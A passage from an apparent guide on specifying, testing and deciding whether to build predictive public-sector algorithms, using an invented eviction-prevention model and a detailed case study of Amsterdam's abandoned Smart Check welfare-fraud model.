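The broadest argument for not building comes from Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then make decisions about those individuals on the basis of the predictions. They examined eight such systems and concluded that the systems fail even by their developers' own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness. Several of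 their objections apply directly to the invented city:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The households most likely to lose their homes may not be the ones that a caseworker can help most.
- The outcome in the data may differ from the one that matters, as an eviction order differs from losing a home.
- People's futures are hard to predict. Even version A misses half of the endangered households.
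- A proper way to challenge decisions takes staff time, which reduces the savings that justified the system.

Wang and colleagues argue that redesigning the systems would not easily remove these flaws, so developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

One reply is that the city has to choose 1,000 households somehow, and other methods have flaws too. Contacting households at random would reach about 30 of the 600. Caseworkers who choose for themselves may favour tenants they already know. Another reply is that predictions can be useful when people combine them with their own knowledge, as the Colorado child protection trial suggests. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a wrong flag in the city leads to an offer of help, whereas a wrong prediction in a criminal court can keep someone in jail.

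These replies justify comparing the model with realistic alternatives, but random selection is a very weak alternative. The city could call the 1,000 households with the largest arrears. Anyone can understand that rule and object to it, and it needs no training data. If it found 235 endangered households, finding 240 with version C would hardly justify buying a model. The objection about good decisions is the hardest to answer, because the supplier's tests count the households the model finds, not the homes caseworkers save.

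The team should write its stop conditions before the city signs a contract, since it becomes harder to stop once the city has spent money and announced a launch date. For the invented city, they could be:

- The city does not buy the model if tenants raise an objection that no change to the model can meet, and the council agrees with them.
- It does not launch the model if no version that respects the hard limits finds at least 30 more endangered households than the arrears rule does on last year's records.
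- It suspends the model the same day if anyone uses a flag to end a tenancy, or if the system reveals a former partner's address.
- It ends the project after two years if an outside evaluator finds no sign that the calls help people keep their homes.

Each condition needs a named person who checks it and another who can stop the project. The figure of 30 is a judgement, and the council could reasonably choose a different one, but it should do so before it sees the results. If somebody wants to relax a condition later, the council should vote on the change in public.

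Deciding to stop doesn't help the 600 households that will lose their homes, so the city also needs a plan for its ten caseworkers. They could start with families that have a court date, then take referrals from the advice charity and contact the households with the largest arrears. If the city spends the model's budget on another caseworker, the team can contact 100 more households.

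## Writing requirements that can be tested

The city can act on its stop conditions, like any other requirement, only if someone can measure whether they have been met. If a requirement says only that "the system shall be fair", a supplier doesn't know exactly what to build, an auditor has nothing to check, and a tenant who thinks the model is unfair can't show that the city broke its promise.

### The parts of a requirement

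Volere, the template the Homesound researchers used for their last version, gives each requirement its own card. Robertson and Robertson (2009), in *Atomic Requirements*, who created the template, explain what goes on it. Four parts matter most here:

- the description, one sentence that states the requirement
- the reason, which they call the rationale
- the source, or originator, who is the person who raised it
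- the fit criterion, which has to be an objective measurement

The card also has space for a priority, for other requirements that conflict with this one, and for a history of approvals.

Their example is a library product that has to identify all of a borrower's outstanding loans, because librarians need to know what is overdue before they extend a loan. The requirement comes from the chief librarian, and a loan counts as outstanding if it expired today or earlier. A programmer can build that rule directly, and a tester can check it using just a few loans with different dates. No such rule can determine whether a household will lose its home, so the fit criterion for a learned model has to specify an error rate, the households and period to measure it on, and who measures it.

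Two parts of the card need changes for affected non-users. The source field should name a group and a session, and note if a proxy spoke, because the housing office must never learn which tenants took part. The card also has two scores from 1 to 5, one for the customer's benefit if the requirement is met and one for the damage if it isn't. The housing office, as the customer, might score the damage from a leaked address as 3, but the former partner who has to move again would score it as 5, so the city should ask affected groups for their own scores.

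Engineers in other fields already write measurable requirements for people outside the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives two requirements for a self-driving car. The car must get into the correct lane for a turn, and it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always meet the first requirement and still cause crashes, so Khlaaf argues that meeting the makers' intentions does not make a system safe for others.

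### Four vague sentences, rewritten

The team can turn a principle into a requirement by asking who would suffer if the city ignored it, what would happen to them, and how an outsider could tell. The examples below show possible results for the invented city, one for each kind of requirement. Their thresholds are illustrative, and the council would have to set the real ones.

"The system shall be fair" becomes an ethical limit:

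- **Description:** The city must not use a version of the model that finds a much smaller share of endangered households with a disabled tenant than of other endangered households.
- **Reason:** A missed household gets no call, and a disabled tenant may struggle to find another suitable home.
- **Source:** Disabled tenants, in the interview sessions.
- **Fit criterion:** On last year's outcomes, the gap is at most ten percentage points. The city's audit team measures it, not the supplier.

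The model in the earlier example would fail, because its detection rates of 30% and 52% are 22 points apart. But only 60 of the endangered households included a disabled tenant, so the true rate for them could plausibly be from 19% to 43%. At 43% the gap would be nine points, so a supplier could argue that the model might have passed. The fit criterion should therefore state that the model passes or fails on the measured gap. The criterion covers only one meaning of fairness, so a limit on wrong flags would need its own card.

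"Respect privacy" becomes a privacy requirement:

- **Description:** No screen, letter, export or summary may show the address or phone number of a former partner who has left the tenancy.
- **Reason:** A violent tenant could use it to find them.
- **Source:** Former partners still on a tenancy file. Survivors of abuse, whom the advice charity contacted, spoke for them.
- **Fit criterion:** Testers add 300 fictional former partners, each with unique contact details, to a copy of the files and produce every type of output for each one. None of the details appear.

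A system that passes this test could still leak addresses. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% here. That is good enough for an ordinary program, because one that reads the wrong field will usually do so every time. A language model that summarises visit notes might reveal an address only occasionally, and at a rate of 1% it would reveal ten in 1,000 summaries. Removing the contact details from everything the language model reads would be safer.

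"Keep a human in the loop" becomes an oversight requirement:

- **Description:** The caseworker handling a household must be able to recognise a wrong flag and remove it the same day, without a manager's approval.
- **Reason:** An unnecessary call can frighten a tenant or reveal the arrears to whoever answers.
- **Source:** Tenants at risk of a wrong flag, in the sessions about the fictional tenant Sam.
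- **Fit criterion:** Each month, the city adds five fictional households with a clear error in the file to the list. Over a year, caseworkers cancel at least 48 of these 60 flags before anyone would have called. Every cancellation reaches all programs that use the flag by the end of the day.

The correct answers for the fictional households are known, so the test can check whether caseworkers cancel the right flags. Counting cancellations would be easier, but caseworkers could cancel hundreds of flags without choosing the right ones. The errors in the fictional cases are more obvious than most real ones, so the result will probably overstate how well caseworkers catch errors.

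"Help those most in need" becomes a capability requirement:

- **Description:** The model must find families with children that are about to lose their home, including those the housing office has not dealt with before.
- **Reason:** Caseworkers don't know about these families, and the children may lose their school as well as their home.
- **Source:** Missed families. The advice charity spoke for them.
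- **Fit criterion:** Of the families with children that lost their home last year and had no contact with the office in the year before, the model flags at least 40%. The count includes families that left before a court hearing, as far as the city and the charity can trace them.

The 40% matches the overall detection rate of version C, the least accurate of the supplier's three versions. A supplier can't meet this requirement by doing well only with households the office already knows. "Most in need" could also have meant the tenants with the largest debts or the worst health. Because the requirement is now specific, anyone who prefers one of those meanings can object to it.

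The source line is also useful when somebody wants to change a requirement. If the supplier proposes dropping the one about families because it lowers overall accuracy, the city can look up which group would lose and whom to consult.

### What is hard to test

The city can test the model's accuracy on last year's records, but after launch the calls change who loses a home. If the calls worked very well, the model could look useless, because every family they saved would count as a wrong flag. The city could compare the last 100 households to get a call with the next 100 on the list, which are nearly identical in risk. But if one in ten would lose their home without help, and calls prevent half of those losses, the city would be comparing five lost homes with ten. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the city would need several years of results.

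Trust is also difficult to test, because no record contains it. The team can look for something that would change if tenants lost trust, such as the number of repair requests after the city announces the model. A sharp fall would be a warning, although a mild winter could also reduce requests.

Some requirements, such as "Letters must treat tenants with respect", need a judgement because they have no natural unit of measurement. A readability score would not measure respect. The fit criterion could be that five tenants, paid for their time, read every standard letter before the city uses it, and that the city rewrites any letter that two of them find humiliating. An auditor can check that this happened without defining respect.

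### Six households in a group of 200

Suppose 200 of the city's households belong to one ethnic minority. At the city's average rate of 3%, six of them will lose their homes within a year, and the model finds three. That is 50%, the same as for the whole city, but it would be hasty to conclude that the model works equally well for this group.

Six households are far too few to support that conclusion. The exact 95% interval for three out of six runs from about 12% to 88%, and any detection rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. At a true rate of 12%, the model would find three or more of the six only about 2.5% of the time, and finding three or fewer would be equally rare at 88%. A model with a true rate of only 30% would still find at least three of six in about one year out of four. Even if the model had found none of the six, the interval would reach 46%.

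For a large enough sample, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the detection rate and *n* is the number of households that lose their home. If *p* is 50%, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 96 such households. At six a year, the city would need 16 years to observe that many, and it will have replaced the model long before then.

This problem is common. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites earlier research showing that fairness estimates for minority subgroups can vary enormously even when the whole dataset is large. Combining characteristics, such as ethnicity and disability, makes the groups even smaller. The paper proposes a test that adapts to group size. With better statistics, a city can avoid claiming too much, but an estimate based on six households will still be imprecise.

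The city has at least four other options, and it can write each of them as a requirement.

- **Pool results across cities.** Sixteen similar cities that use the same model would together have about 96 cases in one year. They should pool results for the same minority and not merge different minorities to get a bigger number. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that when small groups are absorbed into larger ones, the majority's pattern overwrites theirs. Pooling can also hide one city where the model works badly.
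- **Review the cases.** Somebody reads the files of all three missed households and talks to those who are willing. If all three paid their rent in cash and the payments reached the records weeks late, the city can look for the same fault in the other 197 files.
- **Set rules for the inputs.** Rent accounts must be complete and up to date for at least 98% of the group, the same standard as for everyone else. The city can check this for all 200 households without waiting for anyone to lose a home, though good records don't guarantee good predictions.
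- **Adopt a cautious default.** Until there is enough evidence, the city treats the model as unproven for this group. It may not describe the model as fair to them, and no one may treat a missing flag as a sign that a household is safe. The city could also set aside 20 of the 100 contacts it considered reserving, for referrals from the minority's own organisations. That doesn't require a list of who belongs to the group.

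Case review seems the best place to start, because it takes only a few days and may reveal a cause. The cautious default should apply regardless.

### Recent tools for specifying and checking

Context specification helps a team decide what to measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process in which the team collects people's concerns, defines the concept behind each one, and lists what an evaluator could observe. The team records the results in a "Context Brief", which also separates questions a computer test can answer from those that require watching the system in use. In the paper's example, a rail company wants AI to rank job applicants, and one concern is that staff might rely on the tool too much. The evidence would include how often recruiters override a ranking and whether they read the AI's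 summary before the application.

The rail company is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real organisations to future work. The example also shows how easily a brief can leave out affected non-users. The team's list of stakeholders includes the job candidates, but the sample brief names only recruiters, a hiring manager and an operations representative.

REAL is a framework for using failures to improve requirements. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, a paper for the RE 2026 conference, start from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

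D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions about the world (D) hold and the system behaves as specified (S), the requirements (R) are met. A failure is a realistic situation in which this does not hold. The team groups similar failures, identifies the obstacle that causes them, and changes the system, the requirement or the assumptions.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on automatic braking in a driving simulator. The car consistently failed to recognise children well enough to brake. A larger model was more accurate but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances. Retraining on 50 examples of failures barely helped, but retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children ended the collisions in normal weather. Without retraining, a rule that made the car brake gently when it was only 30% confident cut collisions with children from 100% of runs to 8% (two of 25). The exact 95% confidence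 interval for that 8% extends to 26%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The study involved no real stakeholders, did not compare the method with another, and left fairness and privacy to future work.

In the invented city, missing a family that leaves before its court hearing would count as a failure. The city could fix this by adding other kinds of loss to the training data. But REAL also allows a team to narrow its assumptions, which is risky here. The city could declare that the model is only for households with two years of records. The model's test results might improve, while families without those records would get no calls. If the city excludes anyone this way, it should have to give them another way to get help.

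Outsiders can also check the whole process. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions for six roles, from leaders to "impacted communities", and a grid for grading both how the organisation worked and what resulted. One serious failing anywhere limits the overall rating, so excellent documentation can't make up for having no complaints procedure. The grid's row on stakeholder input to the model needs correcting before use, because its wording is reversed and the top grade describes input that the team ignored.

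Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a document-tagging tool that a private firm had abandoned and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also interviewed six experts. One question for leaders is why they decided to work on an AI system for homelessness. In the housing case, a staff member who used the tool wanted concrete information about its effects on people and had no way to get it. Three teams had worked on the model, so some knowledge of earlier decisions was missing.

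These findings are useful, but all seven people interviewed about the housing tool worked on it or used it. The questions for affected people are few and general, and one interviewee doubted that people in need of housing would understand them. The researchers also didn't examine the systems' data or performance, so they tested only the half of the framework that concerns process. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance, but a city could make it a condition of the contract.

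In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) borrow the "assurance case" from aviation and similar fields. An assurance case presents the argument and evidence that a system meets a requirement, which experts or regulators then check. Zhou and Chen applied the approach to a system that shortlists job applicants. Their method begins with users' requirements, so the city would have to add its tenants' requirements.

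### Checks after launch

It takes a year to learn whether a household has kept its home, so the city also needs signals that arrive sooner.

| What the city logs | How often someone checks | What happens if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rent accounts with missing or late payments | Daily | The city pauses new flags until the data is repaired |
| Number of flags in each district, by model version | Each time the model scores households | The supplier explains any sudden change |
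| Fictional errors that caseworkers caught, and time per flag | Monthly | Caseworkers get more time or training |
| Results of the test with 300 fictional former partners | After every software update | The update does not go live |
| Homes lost, with and without a flag | Yearly | The audit team repeats the tests for each group |

These records are in addition to the ones the city keeps for answering challenges. Each item should serve a particular fit criterion, because logs about struggling households are sensitive. In Kim and colleagues' grid, the top grade for monitoring also requires regular interviews with users and affected people, which could reveal harms that nobody thought to log.

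The city should name one official outside the housing office's casework team to accept complaints from anyone, directly or through the advice charity, without requiring proof of a connection to the tenancy. The existing procedure for challenges is designed for tenants, but a former partner, a neighbour or a relative who took in an evicted family has no tenancy number and may not know which department to call. The official matches each complaint to a requirement. If none fits, the team has probably missed one and should write it.

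To decide which changes reopen the requirements, the city can write down the conditions for which it designed the system. Khlaaf recommends this for AI in general, adapting the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. For the city, the conditions might include ten caseworkers, the current eviction law and rent data that is no more than a week old. When one of them changes, the team reviews the requirements that depend on it:

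- If three caseworkers leave, the others can contact only 700 households, and the city has to decide who drops off the list.
- If the government cuts housing benefit, different families will be in danger, and tests on last year's records may no longer mean much.
- If the supplier retrains the model, the audit team repeats every test, including those for each group, before the new version goes live.
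- If another department asks for the flags, the city treats this as a new use and reopens the ethical limits and privacy requirements as well as the list of affected people.

The council's stop conditions already cover the worst events, such as a leaked address. The city should add one for missing evidence, because otherwise an organisation could keep a failing system running by not measuring it. If the supplier withholds the data for a test, or the yearly audit doesn't take place, the official who supervises the model suspends it until somebody has done the missing test or audit. Caseworkers then switch to the fallback they practise each year.

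## A case from start to finish: Amsterdam's welfare application check

Amsterdam tried a procedure close to the invented city's on real people, using a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing the model in 2019, then assessed its effects, consulted welfare recipients, tested for bias, ran a pilot and abandoned the project.

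Amsterdam also let outsiders examine the model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports designed its own tests for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the city ran them because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures mean little. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, adds interviews with officials and critics.

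### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass a suspicious application to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late while they investigate. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The welfare policy adviser Harry Bodaar told the Pulitzer Center that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

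Smart Check was eventually supposed to replace the caseworker's first look. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find problems in a higher share of them, and reduce bias. It also hoped to protect applicants, because anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

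These aims are compatible in principle, since both depend on finding errors early, but the city investigated the applicants who were flagged. If the main purpose was to prevent debt, the city could have helped people fill in the application form, which requires no prediction.

### The model and the checks around it

The final model used 15 data points, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data that could stand in for ethnic origin, such as postcodes. The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

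The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. Staff can see what raised a score, so a single flag is easier to question, but detecting bias requires comparing whole groups of applicants.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so it covered only people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. The city admitted that staff had applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could learn to flag that group too often.

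Amsterdam carried out a data protection impact assessment, the IAMA human rights assessment, a further AI assessment and a quick security scan, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The entry also describes three human checks. One enforcement employee decided whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. Staff received training and written instructions on automation bias. On paper, this process is more careful than most of those studied in research on human review.

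### The council that said stop

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises its objections:

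- Treating age, among other variables, as a risk factor for fraud is discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

In its letter, the Council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. Other figures suggest this was about right. Caseworkers flagged around 7% of people, and more than half of the investigations found nothing, so investigations found something for less than 3.5% of people.

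The city made real changes, reducing the number of variables and dropping age, and Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the model's development. But the Council had asked the city to stop, and the city instead treated its letter as a list of faults to fix and carried on. Removing age did not address the objection that the whole exercise was disproportionate.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported the model. He thought its members were too emotional and feared another scandal. He may have been right about their mood, but that doesn't affect whether the argument from 3% is sound. People who don't claim benefits also tend to misjudge those who do, as the surveys of claimants found.

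The Council stopped engaging with the project after that. The municipality abolished the Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The published explanation does not mention Smart Check. Amsterdam later set up a new advisory council on welfare. It has at most twelve seats, and *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) reserves at least six of them for clients or representatives of their organisations.

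### Four ways to count a wrong flag

Before the pilot, the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged. This was a good way to test the model because the reinvestigations had no consequences for the applicants.

Whether the model was fair depended on how the city counted. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model.

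| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong, and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to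 wrongly flag men than women.

The choice is defensible, but it understated the gap for blameless applicants. Among people who did not need investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The measures differ because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as worth investigating. Even if the city had equalised its measure at 15% for both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged about 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 28% of blameless Dutch ones.

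A more accurate model can improve several measures of bias at once, so Lighthouse Reports seems to go too far in arguing that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. But a model that wrongly flags some applications cannot equalise all four measures when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. Somebody has to choose between the measures, and that choice affects who bears which harm, so applicants had as much reason to be consulted on it as on the list of variables.

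The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased the other way and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the data

To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had needed investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not. The city did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and needing investigation.

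By the city's measure, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He argued that such bias would be hard to detect.

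### The pilot

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than a caseworker's. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both biases had reversed since the first tests. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

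The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of the cases in its training data needed investigation, compared with perhaps 7% of ordinary applications. Suppose a pattern of answers is twice as common among problem cases as among others. In the training data, where the two kinds are about equally frequent, someone with that pattern has a 67% chance of being a problem case, well above the 0.56 cut-off. Among ordinary applications, someone with the same pattern has only about a 13% chance. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain than the excess flags, which it thinks the city could easily have fixed with a higher cut-off.

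Chance may explain part of the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 of the 800 women were wrongly flagged. If the model treated both groups identically, a gap at least that large would still occur about 15% of the time. This may be why Openresearch.amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive, although the same numbers could also fit Lighthouse Reports' description of new biases.

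The sources disagree more directly about performance. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and that false positives fell. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it explains its method and has published its data. The sources also differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. The register describes a human check after the model had flagged an application. If the register is right, reviewers already knew the model's recommendation, and any who deferred to it would have made a wrong flag look correct.

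### Errors nobody looked for

In the pilot, unflagged applications went to ordinary income staff, and investigators looked at one only if those staff thought something seemed wrong and referred it. Lighthouse Reports mentions false negatives in the pilot, so the city evidently counted some missed cases, but probably only those that staff noticed. An error that both the model and the staff overlooked would have counted as a correct decision.

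The training data had the same gap, so the model could not learn from the mistakes that caseworkers usually missed.

A random check of unflagged cases, like the one for the invented city, would have given a better count. But here a full check means an investigation, and at a rate of 3%, about 194 of every 200 people checked would have gone through one only for the statistics. A lighter check of their paperwork, with no home visits or penalties, would have been easier to justify. It would also have helped people who were unknowingly receiving too much and would later have to pay it back.

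### When the project ended, and why

Sources give different dates because the project ended in stages. The register dates the pilot from April to July 2023 and gives September 2023 as the end date, which is probably when the tool went out of use. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the pilot's end to August, and Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed on 17 April, evidently in 2024. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, puts the end in autumn 2024, but this conflicts with Lighthouse's own account of its methods and is probably a mistake.

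The project team wanted to continue. De Koning would have liked about 12 more months of testing, although he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Earlier that month, De Zwart had advised the city to stop, because the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

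An elected politician stopped the model based on a bias test. The human checks could not have stopped it, because they covered one application at a time.

The condition that the model failed was also too vague. Openresearch.amsterdam describes it as preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty", which no pilot of 1,600 applications could establish. Without a fit criterion, such as a maximum acceptable gap between named groups, the result depended on how cautious the alderman was, and a bolder politician could have taken the same inconclusive analysis as permission to continue.

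The list of groups was also incomplete. The city told the Pulitzer Center that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Parents were an obvious group to include, because the Fraud Scorecard, an older system Amsterdam had used, counted parenthood as a risk factor. A late payment also affects the applicant's children, who did not apply themselves.

Amsterdam consulted more people than most cities do, but its elected council learned of the model only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. By then the city had spent years on the work. It later estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and some of her colleagues wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

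### Two cases with fewer safeguards

Rotterdam began using a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation in 2017. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model ranked every recipient in the city, and the roughly 1,000 with the highest scores each year faced investigation. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at detecting fraud than random selection.

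Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether particular groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. It put the model on hold in 2021 and said that similar internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. By then the city had been using the model to choose people for about four years, compared with a few months in Amsterdam.

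The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. The national tax authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal put families into debt and led the government to resign in 2021. One of the authorities' tools was a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how they suspended the benefits of people the model selected. They also had to recover enough money to cover the operation's cost, which gave them an incentive to take money whether or not the accusations were correct.

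A bias test alone would not have prevented this. Lighthouse Reports points out that the extent of the model's role remains unclear, and the suspensions and the financial incentive would have harmed people however the authorities had selected them. In Amsterdam, a person took another look after a flag, so a wrong flag did much less harm. Specifying what happens after a flag seems at least as important as specifying the model's accuracy.

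### Did the safeguards work, or was the aim wrong?

One lesson from Amsterdam is that the safeguards worked. The city tested the model on real applications, found that it was neither clearly fair nor better than caseworkers, and stopped before the model had affected many people. The comparison with Rotterdam supports this view, as does the city's return to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found that return the difficult part of the decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

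The other lesson is that no version of Smart Check would have been acceptable. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend and had still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do in future. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the Council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. She agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, and said the Council had always said so.

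This position has gained some support since. Amnesty International (2026) defines risk profiling as assessing whether a person or group is likely to break a law or rule. In *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*, van Trigt (2026) reports that the organisation wants governments to ban algorithms that do this and to stop using them in the meantime. Van Trigt also reports strikingly little evidence that the algorithms work. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks such systems for government ministries, would still allow profiling welfare recipients under strict conditions.

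Under a ban, the city would still have to decide which applications to check. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone equally but intruded on all of them. Random checks would also treat applicants equally, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 checks would find no fraud. When caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, just under half of the investigations find a problem, though some of these problems are ordinary mistakes.

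Both lessons seem partly right. The pilot showed whether the model was fair and accurate enough, but it could not settle the Council's question of whether the city should screen every applicant's data to find so few cases. The city council could have decided that in a public vote in 2022, before Amsterdam used the model on real applicants. The safeguards would still have been necessary if the city council had approved the model.

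The city seems to have moved towards the Council's view. Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, describes a welfare application as a request for help and says the city wants to move away from its emphasis on control.

De Zwart suggested that an algorithm could instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A national system shows that an algorithm meant to help people still needs limits. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits service has used a model to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the service had found through the model. But the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that colleagues who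 look for abuse could read the advisers' notes on conversations with parents. A parent who tells an adviser about a mistake in order to avoid a debt could therefore be giving evidence to a fraud investigator. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* reported on 5 December 2026 that the service was still using the model and had not entered it in the public register.
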